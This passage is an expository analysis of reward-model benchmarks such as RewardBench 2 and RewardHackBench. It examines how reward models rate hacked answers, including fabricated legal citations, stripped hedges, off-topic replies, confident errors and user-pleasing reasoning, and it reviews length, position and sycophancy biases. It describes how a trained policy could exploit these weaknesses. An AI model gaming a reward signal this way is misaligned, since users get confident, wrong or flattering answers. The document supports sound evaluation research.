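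RM-Bench takes its prompts from existing evaluations such as AlpacaEval and MATH, and RewardBench mostly does the same. Malik and colleagues object that developers also use these evaluations to test the finished policies. If a benchmark shares prompts with those tests, a correlation between its scores and the test results may come from the overlap. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are therefore new questions from real chatbot users, checked for overlap with 20 common evaluations.

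Most items in RewardBench 2 have one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model must score the good one highest. Random scores would achieve this 25% of the time. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but part of that drop comes from the format. If a reward model beats each bad answer 90% of the time and the three comparisons are independent, it beats all three 73% of the time. The comparisons are not actually independent because they share the same good answer, so accuracy on pairs cannot be converted exactly into accuracy on sets of four.

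The makers controlled for authorship in the section where they thought it mattered most, which tests precise constraints such as answering without the letter "u". All four answers to a prompt in that section come from the same model, so that a well-written answer that breaks the constraint doesn't compete with a poorly written one that keeps it. In the other sections they used a wide pool of models, partly because they had found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on.

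One section, called Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. This is one of the few tests that use the size of the scores as well as their order.

RewardBench 2 doesn't pair each style with both correct and incorrect answers, as RM-Bench does, so shortcuts can remain. In the safety section, the good answer declines the request, at least in part, and the other three comply. A reward model that favoured any refusal would do very well there. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns as small programs, then kept those statistically associated with the labels in two separate portions of the data. They found such patterns in RewardBench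 2, but for this benchmark they did not test whether any reward model relies on them.

### Building RewardHackBench

RewardHackBench, from June 2026, returns to strict pairs, with 1,203 of them in 13 subcategories. Of these, 784 concern law, policy and compliance, a domain the other benchmarks lack, where a confident but wrong answer can be harmful and a lay reader may not notice the error. The other 419 are the LLMBar pairs, reused from RewardBench.

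For the legal part, two attorneys admitted to the New York bar drafted or revised the questions and gold answers. They worked from examples that language models had written and from samples of existing legal benchmarks. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each gold answer into a hacked one, with instructions to keep the length and structure and introduce one particular flaw. Three American law students reviewed every pair under an attorney's supervision. They accepted a pair if it met six criteria:

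- The question is realistic and coherent.
- The gold answer responds to it and has no major legal, factual or reasoning errors.
- The hacked answer contains the intended flaw but is fluent and plausible.
- It has that flaw and not several unrelated ones.
- It roughly matches the gold answer in length, structure, tone and detail, unless the subcategory is about presentation.
- It isn't obviously worse for some other reason, such as bad grammar or missing formatting.

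The reviewers sent usable but imperfect pairs back for small edits and checked them again, and they discarded the rest.

Liu and colleagues split the legal pairs within each subcategory. They used 157 to work out their edits to reward models and 79 to choose how strong the edits should be. The other 548 legal pairs and all 419 LLMBar pairs form the test set of 967. They report the scores of eight open reward models on this set.

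LLMBar therefore makes up 43% of the test set, and the controls on the legal pairs don't apply to it. Its good and bad answers often come from different models, and nobody matched their lengths for this benchmark. The pairs have also been public since 2023, and RewardBench included them. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, and they suspect that some developers had tuned their models to RewardBench.

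### Does matching by length work?

Across the legal pairs, the hacked answers average 1.01 times as many words as the gold ones. Reward models process text as tokens, however, and the token counts may still differ. An appendix to HARVE gives the gap in tokens for some subcategories, measured on the training pairs.

| Flaw in the hacked answer | Mean word ratio, all pairs | Extra tokens, training pairs | Pairs within five tokens |
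|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | 1.056 | +36 to +44 | 1 or 2 of 18 |
| Inflated citations | 1.001 | +28 to +43 | 0 of 19 |
| Missing legal element | 1.005 | −4 to −3 | 5 or 6 of 20 |
| Missing hedges | 0.995 | −1 to 0 | 14 to 17 of 20 |

The ranges arise because reward models differ in how they split text into tokens. The form of legal citations probably explains the mismatch between words and tokens. "247 A.3d 711 (Pa. Super. Ct. 2020)" is seven words, but a model splits the numbers and abbreviations into many more tokens.

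In the two citation subcategories, a reward model may prefer the hacked answer because it favours citations or because it favours longer text. The hedging pairs don't have this problem, since most of them are almost identical in length. A simple check would be to run the benchmark with a "reward model" that only counts tokens. If it scored far from 50% in some subcategory, length could explain other models' results there.

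Matching the word count can introduce a second difference between the answers. In the example pair that Liu and colleagues publish, a tenant asks about defences to an eviction, the procedural steps to take, and what the courts will consider. The gold answer has about 120 words and the hacked one about 127. The hacked answer drops most of the procedural advice, including filing a response in court on time and attending hearings, to make room for a dubious Pennsylvania case and a section of the California Civil Code. A reward model could score the gold answer higher because it is more complete, even if the problems with the citations had no effect on the score.

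### One author for the hacked answers

GPT-5-mini wrote the hacked answer in every legal pair, while attorneys handled the gold answer. If GPT-5-mini has a recognisable style, a reward model might favour or penalise that style regardless of the flaw in the answer.

None of the eight reward models was built on a GPT model, so the bias of reward models towards their own base model doesn't directly apply. But Malik and colleagues also found that reward models trained on preference data with many answers from Tulu, a family of open models, favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on other data did. Training on GPT-style text could similarly affect how reward models score that style. The direction and size of any such effect in RewardHackBench are unknown.

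One way to measure the effect of rewriting alone would be to have GPT-5-mini rewrite the gold answers without adding a flaw. If a reward model scored these rewrites above the originals 60% of the time, then scoring hacked answers above the originals at about the same rate would be no evidence that the flaw had raised their scores. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of answers tailored to individual users, uses other checks. It measures how many words the paired answers share, compares their use of function words such as "the" and "of", and paraphrases the answers to see whether reward models still score them correctly.

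Errors that a model was told to make may be easier to detect than errors it makes by itself. Malik and colleagues tested this while building the factuality section of RewardBench 2. Some wrong answers came from models told to include subtle mistakes, and others from models answering normally. Reward models performed worst when all the wrong answers came from the latter. If that holds for legal answers, RewardHackBench somewhat overstates how robust reward models are.

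### Sampling error

After the split, each legal subcategory has between 62 and 70 test pairs, and the smallest LLMBar subcategory has 46. With so few pairs, luck has a large effect on the rate. Suppose a reward model prefers the gold answer in 15 of 70 pairs, or 21%. A standard 95% interval for the rate over all pairs of that kind, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

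with p = 15/70, n = 70 and z = 1.96. It runs from about 13% to 32%. The reward model clearly does worse than chance on such pairs, but the data don't tell us whether it fails two times in three or seven times in eight.

The uncertainty is larger for scores near 50%. With 46 pairs, the margin is about 1.96 × √(0.25/46), or 14 points either way, so scores of 45% and 55% on that subcategory are both compatible with guessing. The average over all 967 test pairs has a margin of about 3 points.

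Comparing two reward models requires a different calculation because both have scored the same pairs. Only the pairs on which they disagree help show which is better. Suppose the first model prefers the gold answer in 50 of 70 pairs and the second in 45, and they disagree on 15 pairs, of which the first gets 10 right and the second 5. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time, so the gap of 7 percentage points is weak evidence that the first is better.

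RM-Bench's 129 chat prompts give 387 hard comparisons, but these are not all independent, because the three from each prompt concern the same fact and the same error. Treating all 387 as independent gives a margin of error of 5 points when accuracy is near 50%, whereas 129 independent comparisons would give almost 9. The true margin is somewhere between the two, depending on how often a reward model gets all three comparisons from a prompt right or all three wrong.

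Liu and colleagues report 104 rates, for eight reward models on 13 subcategories. Even if every 95% interval is calculated correctly, about five will miss the true rate. The lowest of the 104 rates is likely to be too low, just as the highest proxy score in best-of-N tends to be too high. A second set of pairs with the same flaw would probably give a higher rate. A failure that appears in several reward models is more convincing than the worst score alone, though if the models scored the same 70 pairs, quirks in those pairs could affect all of them.

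## Thirteen kinds of hacked answer and the scores of eight open models

RewardHackBench sorts its pairs into 13 subcategories, each with its own kind of flaw. Eight open reward models scored the gold answer above the hacked one in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 test pairs. The gap between models can be much wider within a single subcategory. On the 62 pairs with made-up sources, one model scored the gold answer higher 61 times and another only 21 times.

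### The flaws

Three of the five categories are legal. The other two consist of LLMBar pairs under new names.

| Category | Subcategory | The hacked answer... | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | Made-up sources | cites American court cases that don't exist | 62 |
| | Legalese padding | reaches the same conclusion in heavier legal language | 69 |
| | Citation inflation | adds citations that don't support the point | 67 |
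| Broken reasoning | Missing elements | leaves out one part of a legal test | 70 |
| | Burden inversion | names the wrong side as the one that must prove its case | 70 |
| Sycophancy | User-aligned reasoning | bends the reasoning towards what the user seems to want | 70 |
| | Safety disclaimers | gives legal disclaimers in place of an answer | 70 |
| | Hedge stripping | drops words such as "likely" and "generally" | 70 |
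| Off topic | Neighbor drift | answers a similar question from the same dataset | 134 |
| | Instruction drift | follows a version of the instruction that GPT-4 altered | 92 |
| Polished error | Confident errors | comes from GPT-4, which tried to write something attractive but bad | 47 |
| | Subtle errors | comes from ordinary preference data and has a real flaw | 100 |
| | Crafted distractors | comes from researchers who wrote it to mislead | 46 |

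A legal test lists what one side has to prove. To win a negligence claim in an American court, for example, an injured person must normally prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. A missing-elements answer might reach the right conclusion but leave out causation. A burden-inversion answer might cover all four but say that the defendant has to disprove them.

Hedge stripping is a smaller change, such as turning "a court would likely enforce this clause" into "a court would enforce this clause". The makers group it with safety disclaimers under sycophancy, although disclaimers add caution to an answer and hedge stripping removes it.

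Two flaws can also overlap. In the published pair about a tenant facing eviction, the hacked answer cites a Pennsylvania case, "Garcia v. Evergreen Props.", and section 1941.1 of the California Civil Code, although the tenant never mentions a state.

The makers describe these additions as fabricated or unsupported authority. The cited section of the California code exists, but it lists what a rented home must have, and the hacked answer cites it in a sentence about escrow. So the pair seems to contain an invented case and a real but irrelevant statute, which are the flaws of two separate subcategories. If a reward model scored the hacked answer higher, either flaw could have been the reason.

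### The scores

For each reward model, the makers used the legal training pairs to find the three or four subcategories with the lowest gold-preference rates, then measured the rates for those subcategories on the test pairs. Using separate pairs to choose the subcategories avoids the bias of picking the worst test scores afterwards.

Missing elements and hedge stripping were among the weakest subcategories for all eight models, so the table lists only the others. The last column is the simple average of a model's rates on the eight legal subcategories, calculated from the two columns before it.

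| Reward model | Size | Other weak subcategories | Weak subcategories | Remaining legal subcategories | All legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | Made-up sources, citation inflation | 52.2% | 87.8% | 70.0% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8B | User-aligned reasoning, safety disclaimers | 58.9% | 89.7% | 74.3% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | Made-up sources, citation inflation | 45.7% | 85.2% | 65.5% |
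| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | Citation inflation, safety disclaimers | 73.9% | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | Citation inflation, user-aligned reasoning | 68.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8B | Citation inflation | 58.2% | 89.3% | 77.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8B | Legalese padding, citation inflation | 66.0% | 94.9% | 80.5% |
| InternLM2-reward | 20B | Legalese padding, citation inflation | 73.3% | 92.5% | 82.9% |

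On average, the models scored the gold answer higher in 62% of pairs in their weak subcategories and 90% of pairs in the remaining legal subcategories. Every model has this gap, which ranges from 16 points for Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 to almost 40 for GRM-Llama-3.2.

GRM-Llama-3.2 also has the worst single result. It scored the gold answer higher in only 15 of the 70 hedge-stripping pairs (21.4%), far below chance. FsfairX got 28 of the 70 right (40.0%), with a 95% interval of about 29% to 52%, which is barely compatible with guessing. But FsfairX also scored the hacked answer higher in 18 of the 20 hedge-stripping pairs in the training set. Over all 90 pairs, it got a third right, with an interval of about 24% to 44%, which is not compatible with guessing.

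The largest contrast between models is on made-up sources, where Skywork-V2-Qwen3 got 33.9% and the larger InternLM2 model got 98.4%.

### Which flaws get through

Hedge stripping has the lowest average score over the eight models, at about 60%, followed by missing elements at about 62%. Burden inversion has the highest. Six of the eight models got all 70 of its pairs right, so it is almost useless for comparing their robustness, but it does show that these models can notice some legal errors in a fluent answer of the right length.

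Burden inversion and missing elements are both flaws of reasoning, and GPT-5-mini wrote the hacked answers for both. Their scores may differ because a burden-inversion answer contains a false statement. Both answers in a burden-inversion pair also have the same legal standards, citations and outcome, so the false statement may contradict the rest of the hacked answer. A missing-elements answer can be entirely true, so to mark it down, a reward model must have learned the whole legal test and detect that a part is missing.

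Hedge stripping fits this explanation fairly well, because the two answers share almost all their words and nothing in the hacked one needs to look wrong. The makers did not test the explanation, but one could do so by writing new hacked answers to the missing-elements questions that add a false element instead of leaving out a true one. If reward models did much better on those, omission would probably be what makes the original questions difficult.

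A bias towards confident writing is another possible explanation for the hedge-stripping results. GRM-Llama-3.2, FsfairX and RM-Mistral scored the hedge-stripped answer higher in 20, 18 and 16 of the 20 training pairs. Safety disclaimers were not among the weakest subcategories for any of the three, so each scored the disclaimer-filled answer higher in at most 3 of 20. Such a bias would produce both results. However, an answer made of disclaimers also fails to answer the question, which could be enough to explain its low scores.

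The smaller InternLM2 model doesn't fit this pattern. It scored the hedge-stripped answer higher in 13 of 20 training pairs and the disclaimer-filled one higher in 8 of 20. Because it often made both kinds of mistake, a bias towards confidence can't be its only problem.

These opposite flaws also make the average for the sycophancy category hard to interpret. A reward model that always scored the more confident answer higher would get about 0% on hedge stripping and 100% on safety disclaimers. Its average across the two would be 50%, the same as for a model that guessed.

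In the two citation subcategories, the smallest Skywork model scored the hacked answer higher in 13 of 18 training pairs with made-up sources and 11 of 19 with inflated citations. A bias towards citations, or towards the extra tokens they add, would explain both figures without any difference in how well the model recognises real cases.

The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model probably didn't reach 98.4% on made-up sources by marking down all citations, because it scored the hacked answer higher in 6 of the 19 training pairs with inflated citations. It may have learned what plausible case names and reporter numbers look like, or it may be responding to some other feature of the sources GPT-5-mini made up. Pairs in which the gold answer cites a real case and the hacked answer cites a fake one of the same length would help separate these possibilities.

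The exact averages are less reliable than the order of the subcategories. On the 20 hedge-stripping pairs in the training set, the eight models scored the gold answer higher in 37% of comparisons, against about 60% on the 70 test pairs. For missing elements, the rates were 49% on the training pairs and about 62% on the test pairs. The models hadn't been trained on either set at this point, so the training pairs were probably harder. Because all eight models scored the same 20 pairs, a few unusually hard ones could lower every model's rate.

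### Off-topic answers and polished errors

An older experiment covers the five general subcategories in more detail. When Zeng and colleagues released these pairs as LLMBar in 2023, they also tested two reward models from AlpacaFarm, a research project that simulates training on human feedback. One was trained on human labels and the other on labels from language models.

| RewardHackBench name | LLMBar name | Trained on human labels | Trained on language-model labels |
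|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor drift | Neighbor | 38.1% | 17.9% |
| Instruction drift | GPTInst | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Confident errors | GPTOut | 51.1% | 59.6% |
| Subtle errors | Natural | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Crafted distractors | Manual | 32.6% | 26.1% |

Both models did worst on pairs where a good-looking answer responds to the wrong question. The model trained on language-model labels scored the off-topic answer higher in about four out of five of these pairs. Neither model is among the eight in RewardHackBench, and both are old, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing subcategories. The gap between Neighbor and Natural is 32 points for one model and 50 for the other.

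Zeng and colleagues also tried adding general rules to the prompts of language-model judges, including one to prioritize whether the answer honestly does what the user asked. Compared with a simple prompt, the rules raised GPT-4's score from 64.2% to 78.7% on Neighbor and from 76.6% to 86.4% on GPTInst, but only from 76.6% to 77.7% on GPTOut.

GPT-4 therefore had trouble with off-topic answers partly because no one had specified how much weight it should give the instruction. A scalar reward model normally receives only the prompt and the answer, so it has to learn this weighting from its training data. If the weighting is wrong, a developer can't fix it by adding a rule.

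Instruction drift may also be a narrower test than one would expect from its 92 pairs. GPT-4 tended to alter instructions by replacing phrases with related ones, and Zeng and colleagues found the results less diverse than the Neighbor pairs. A reward model that handles this one kind of substitution may do well on most of the subcategory.

### What the average hides

The overall average gives every test pair the same weight, so larger subcategories count for more. The two off-topic subcategories supply 226 of the 967 pairs, or 23%. Neighbor drift alone accounts for 14% of the average, about twice as much as hedge stripping and three times as much as crafted distractors. These weights reflect how many pairs LLMBar contained in 2023, not how common or harmful the flaws are.

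Even a severe weakness in one subcategory can therefore have a modest effect on the average. GRM-Llama-3.2 got 55 of the 70 hedge-stripping pairs wrong, but getting them all right would have raised its average by only 5.7 points. The average probably understates how much those 55 failures would matter to a lawyer choosing a reward model to train a legal assistant.

The weighting can also affect which model looks better. RM-Mistral scored higher than FsfairX on the legal subcategories, 81.0% to 77.6%. But FsfairX scored higher when Lambert and colleagues tested both models on the hard chat section of RewardBench, which combines the LLMBar pairs with 37 others. FsfairX got 65.1% of the section right (297 pairs) and RM-Mistral 58.1% (265 pairs). Depending on how each model did on the 37 other pairs, FsfairX got between 62% and 71% of the LLMBar pairs right, and RM-Mistral between 54% and 63%.

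RM-Mistral looks better for legal answers and FsfairX for following everyday instructions. A combined average doesn't settle which is better overall, because it depends on how many pairs of each kind it includes.

Some of the other models must have done much better on LLMBar. The best of the eight averaged 84.1% over the whole test set, but no model got more than about 83% on the legal pairs, so it must have got at least 85% of the LLMBar pairs right. If both teams ran the models in the same way, that is at least 14 points more than FsfairX and 22 more than RM-Mistral. By comparison, the legal averages of all eight models span only 17 points.

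LLMBar may thus account for much of the ranking by overall average, even though the legal pairs are the new part of RewardHackBench. High LLMBar scores could reflect real improvement in newer reward models, but they could also reflect the tuning to RewardBench that Malik and colleagues suspect.

Equal weights for every subcategory would stop the largest ones from dominating, but the result would still depend on how the makers had divided up the flaws. Lambert and colleagues chose a compromise for RewardBench. Its chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning sections have equal weight in the final score, even though reasoning has four times as many pairs as chat. The older preference test sets have half the weight of the other sections because their labels are noisy and their tasks less clear. For FsfairX, the calculation is

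(99.4 + 65.1 + 87.8 + 86.4 + 0.5 × 74.9) / 4.5 = 83.6

That score still doesn't show the 34-point drop from the chat section to the hard chat section. A developer with a particular use in mind can learn more from the rates on the relevant subcategories than from any general-purpose average.

### Is the gold answer always better?

A low gold-preference rate is evidence of a weakness only if the gold answers are better. This is least clear for legalese padding, where the hacked answer states the same legal conclusion in heavier language. A member of the public would probably be right to prefer the plain version, but a lawyer might not mind the padded one, and neither would get wrong advice from it. Scoring the padded answer higher therefore shows a bias towards a style, not a failure to detect a legal error.

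This problem explains little of the low scores. Legalese padding was among the weakest subcategories for only two models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 and the larger InternLM2. Even these two scored the padded answer higher in only 4 and 3 of the 20 training pairs, respectively. Leaving the subcategory out would probably lower most models' averages.

Hedge stripping matters more because its scores are so low. Removing a hedge makes an answer worse if the law is unsettled or the outcome depends on facts the user hasn't given. If the law is clear, the more direct answer may be better. The reviewers checked that each hacked answer contained the intended flaw, but their published criteria don't include whether the hedge was needed.

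Wrong labels would lower even a perfect reward model's score. If the direct answer was better in a fifth of the pairs because the hedge was unnecessary, a perfect model would score 80%. Two in five labels would have to be wrong for it to score the observed average of 60%, and 55 of the 70 would have to be wrong for it to score 21.4%, as GRM-Llama-3.2 did. Mislabelled pairs could therefore explain some of the low average, but they probably don't explain the worst results.

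A short answer can reasonably leave out an element of a legal claim that is obvious and undisputed, such as the damage a tenant has suffered. Leaving out the element that decides the case is a serious error. RewardHackBench gives both omissions the same label, so its scores don't measure how often a reward model overlooks the serious kind.

The review process makes these doubts harder to settle. The law students saw the name of the intended flaw alongside the question and both answers, so they knew which answer was supposed to be worse before they judged it. The makers don't report how often reviewers agreed with one another.

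Zeng and colleagues used a stricter check for LLMBar. They drew 80 pairs at random and gave each to two team members who had not helped select the pairs and didn't know the labels. The two agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs and 18 of 20 natural ones. The natural sample is small, but the method is sound. Lawyers could check the hedge-stripping pairs the same way, by choosing the better answer without knowing which was gold. If they chose the gold answer 95% of the time, the low scores would be strong evidence of a weakness in the reward models, but at 70%, much of the apparent weakness would be disagreement about good legal writing.

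The new names for the LLMBar subsets can mislead too. RewardHackBench describes "confident errors" as factually wrong, but these answers can be just unhelpful, so a reward model that fails on them may be failing to penalize unhelpful answers rather than false ones. The "subtle errors" pairs were not designed to fool anyone, and they test normal accuracy more than reward hacking.

### Checks from outside

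As of early October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a rerun of RewardHackBench or a critique of its labels. The RewardBench results for FsfairX and RM-Mistral are a partial check, but they cover only two of the eight models and none of the legal pairs.

AIMS Lab's *RewardBench*, a page from a Stanford research group, has answer-by-answer results for 118 test subjects, which may provide more evidence about the LLMBar half. Researchers could use such data to check whether many reward models get the same few pairs wrong. The page also marks RewardBench as saturated, meaning that scores are now too high for the benchmark to separate the best models well.

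Anyone who reruns the legal pairs may run into two technical problems. Interconnects' newsletter article *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes numerical discrepancies in nearly all models with rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding word order that Llama and many other models use. Running the models at 32-bit precision helps. The article also notes that many published reward models have more than one output, so testers have to find out which one is the reward.

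Small numerical differences could change the results for hedge stripping, where the two answers differ by only a few words and may have nearly the same score. A rerun would be more useful if it reported the score gap for every pair. Training pushes a policy to drop its hedges much less when removing "likely" barely raises the score than when it raises the score a lot.

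## Tests that isolate one bias at a time

Researchers can also measure a reward model's vulnerability by changing one feature of an answer without changing its correctness, then recording how the score moves. For example, they might turn a paragraph into a list or add "I'm not entirely sure" at the start. The direction of the shift shows whether the model rewards or penalizes that feature.

A gold-preference rate ignores the size of the shift, which affects how strongly training favours a feature. Suppose two versions of an answer are equally likely at first and differ only in a feature that adds δ to the score. Under the reweighting formula, optimisation makes the version with the feature exp(βδ) times as likely as the other. At β = 5, that is about 1.6 times for a shift of 0.1 and about 148 times for a shift of 1.

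### Why correlation isn't enough

It is easier to compare the average scores of existing answers with and without the feature, but answers that differ in one feature usually differ in others too. The toy reward model from the first section gives soundness a weight of 1 and polish a weight of 0.5. If polished answers typically have the hidden state (2, 1) and plain ones (1, 0), their scores are 2.5 and 1.0. Polish accounts for only 0.5 of the 1.5-point gap, and the rest comes from the polished answers being sounder.

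Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the quantity of interest as an average treatment effect, a term from medical trials:

effect = average of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)

where y₁ and y₀ are the same answer with and without the feature. Usually only one of the two exists, so a language model has to write the other, and it tends to change more than the researchers asked for. GPT-4o, for instance, corrects typing errors while it rewrites.

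To solve this, GPT-4o rewrites the text twice, first removing the feature and then putting it back. The test compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites have lost the original's typing errors, so the errors no longer affect the comparison.

To test this, they added typing errors to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review shouldn't affect its score. One misspelt review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and −5.6 again after a second rewrite restored the vowel. If the original is compared with the first rewrite, an initial vowel seems to lower the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Over the whole set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero however many errors they added, while the estimates from simpler methods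 drifted further from it.

The correction assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended changes in both directions. This is reasonable for typing errors but less so for length, because a model has to drop details to shorten an answer and add them to lengthen it.

### Early findings on length

Length was the first bias researchers studied closely, and the early evidence was mostly correlational. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B reward models on three public preference datasets. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 for WebGPT (general questions), 0.55 for Stack (technical questions) and 0.67 for RLCD (conversations).

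PPO training then made the policies' answers longer, raising the average on WebGPT from 100 tokens to 230. To see how much of the rise in reward came with the extra length, the team grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared those from before and after training within each band. Within these bands, only 2% of the rise remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already near the length limit.

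They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Policies trained this way beat the starting policy in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, against 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the real reward models. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but this can't fully explain the results. On RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than training with the length formula did, but won only 52% of comparisons.

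So these reward models added little to what a target length could achieve. But the correlations don't show that the models rewarded length itself, because the longer answers may have been more informative. Reber and colleagues raised this doubt about later models. In their tests of several leading reward models from RewardBench, the estimated effect of length was much smaller with double rewrites than with natural answers. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly a product of the simpler method.

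### Length in recent open models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest set of single-feature tests, covering five open reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. Malik and colleagues released the fourth, called "AllenAI" in the tables below, alongside RewardBench 2. OpenAssistant published the fifth in 2023, using DeBERTa, an older and smaller kind of language model. It gets 26% of RewardBench 2 right, about the same as guessing, while the other four get between 70% and 89%.

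For the length test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The team kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct solution to about 477 words. A reward model unaffected by length should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the expanded version.

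| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Correlation of score and length, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| AllenAI-Llama-3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |

DeBERTa favors longer answers. It cannot distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of normal length, but it picks the correct one 84% of the time when that one is much longer. The four newer models favor shorter answers, and the AllenAI model loses 25 points of accuracy. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had chosen training data to discourage a preference for long answers.

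The last column shows that longer answers in RewardBench 2 tend to score higher under all five models (the 95% intervals extend about 0.02 either way). For four of the models, this correlation has the wrong sign as an estimate of the effect of verbosity. This may be because the longer answers are better, or because some prompts have both longer answers and higher scores.

The second explanation matters because best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt. The team sampled 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. The average absolute correlation between score and length was 0.32 across all the answers, but only 0.10 within single prompts.

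The penalty for verbosity is partly reasonable, since few people want 477 words on a school maths problem. A reward model may fairly score the long correct solution below the short one, but not below an incorrect one. Llama rewrote each solution only once, so some of the drop could come from mistakes or clumsy wording it added.

### Expressed uncertainty

For most of their other tests, Fein and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with known answers. They took 738 from PlausibleQA (general knowledge), 5,567 from BigBench (a mixture of tasks), 7,468 from a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, and 13,542 from MMLU (academic subjects).

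The test compares putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an option with putting "The answer is" before it. A good reward model should score a plain correct answer highest, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. The first column below is the simple average over the four datasets.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Correlation of preferred confidence and correctness |
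|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1 8B | 5% | 27.1 points | 0.350 ± 0.009 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 8B | 13% | 23.1 points | 0.182 ± 0.007 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 5% | 30.6 points | 0.068 ± 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-3.1 8B | 26% | 22.6 points | 0.271 ± 0.007 |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 9.4 points | 0.001 ± 0.008 |

All five models usually score a wrong answer higher when it sounds certain. This supports the low hedge-stripping scores in RewardHackBench, where it was often unclear whether the hedge was needed. Here the answer is known to be wrong, so the hedge is an improvement. The smallest Skywork model is the only one in both studies, and it does badly in both. But the two tests may not measure quite the same bias, because a sentence of doubt at the start of an answer is much more conspicuous than the word "likely" in the middle.

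The AllenAI model is an exception on PlausibleQA, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time. On the same dataset, it scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one 85% of the time when it had ranked the options correctly, but only 24% of the time when it hadn't. On school maths, the figure was over 99% either way.

For the last column, the team added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which label raised the score most. The correlation between preferred label and accuracy would be high if reward models favoured "high" on questions they got right and "low" on those they got wrong. The highest correlation was 0.35, and DeBERTa's preferred label was unrelated to its accuracy.

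### The position of the right option

A scalar reward model can favour an answer because of where the prompt listed it. To test for this, Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. A language-model judge that reads two answers together may also favour whichever comes first, but a scalar reward model can't have that bias because it scores one answer at a time.

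The standard deviation across the four positions ranged from 0.8 points, for the Skywork Llama model on MMLU, to 27.7 points, for DeBERTa on school maths. The smallest Skywork model varied by 17.2 points on maths and only 1.4 on MMLU. When the prompt listed the options in an ordinary sentence, the Skywork Llama model's accuracy differed between the first and last positions by 24.3 points on maths, but by at most 3.1 points on the other three datasets. A result from one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to a model's position bias in general.

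### Agreeing with a wrong user and a right one

To test sycophancy, the team added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. Regressive sycophancy is agreement with a wrong suggestion, and progressive sycophancy is agreement with a right one. The team used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so there was no good reason for the ranking to change.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
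|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1 8B | 30.8% ± 0.8 | 89.3% ± 0.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 8B | 23.7% ± 0.5 | 95.9% ± 0.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% ± 0.8 | 84.0% ± 0.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-3.1 8B | 58.3% ± 0.7 | 99.6% ± 0.1 |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% ± 0.9 | 60.2% ± 0.9 |

Both rates are necessary because a reward model can score perfectly on one and fail the other. A model that always contradicted the user would have a perfect regressive rate of 0% but also a progressive rate of 0%, and one that always agreed would get 100% on both. The AllenAI model comes closest to always agreeing, although it had ranked all of these questions correctly beforehand.

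DeBERTa ranked the right answer first on all of these questions when the user suggested nothing, but only 60% of the time when the user suggested that answer (second column). Deference to the user can't explain this drop. DeBERTa's rankings may be so fragile that any extra sentence upsets many of them, in which case instability also accounts for part of its 63% regressive rate. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt would show how large that part is.

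Agreeing with the user can help when the reward model is wrong. In a separate analysis, Fein and colleagues took questions that each model had got wrong and had the user suggest the right answer. The AllenAI model switched to it in 70% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the Skywork Llama model in 27% to 50%. The AllenAI model is also swayed more by mistaken users, so a developer can't choose between the two without some idea of how often users will be right.

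### The style of particular language models

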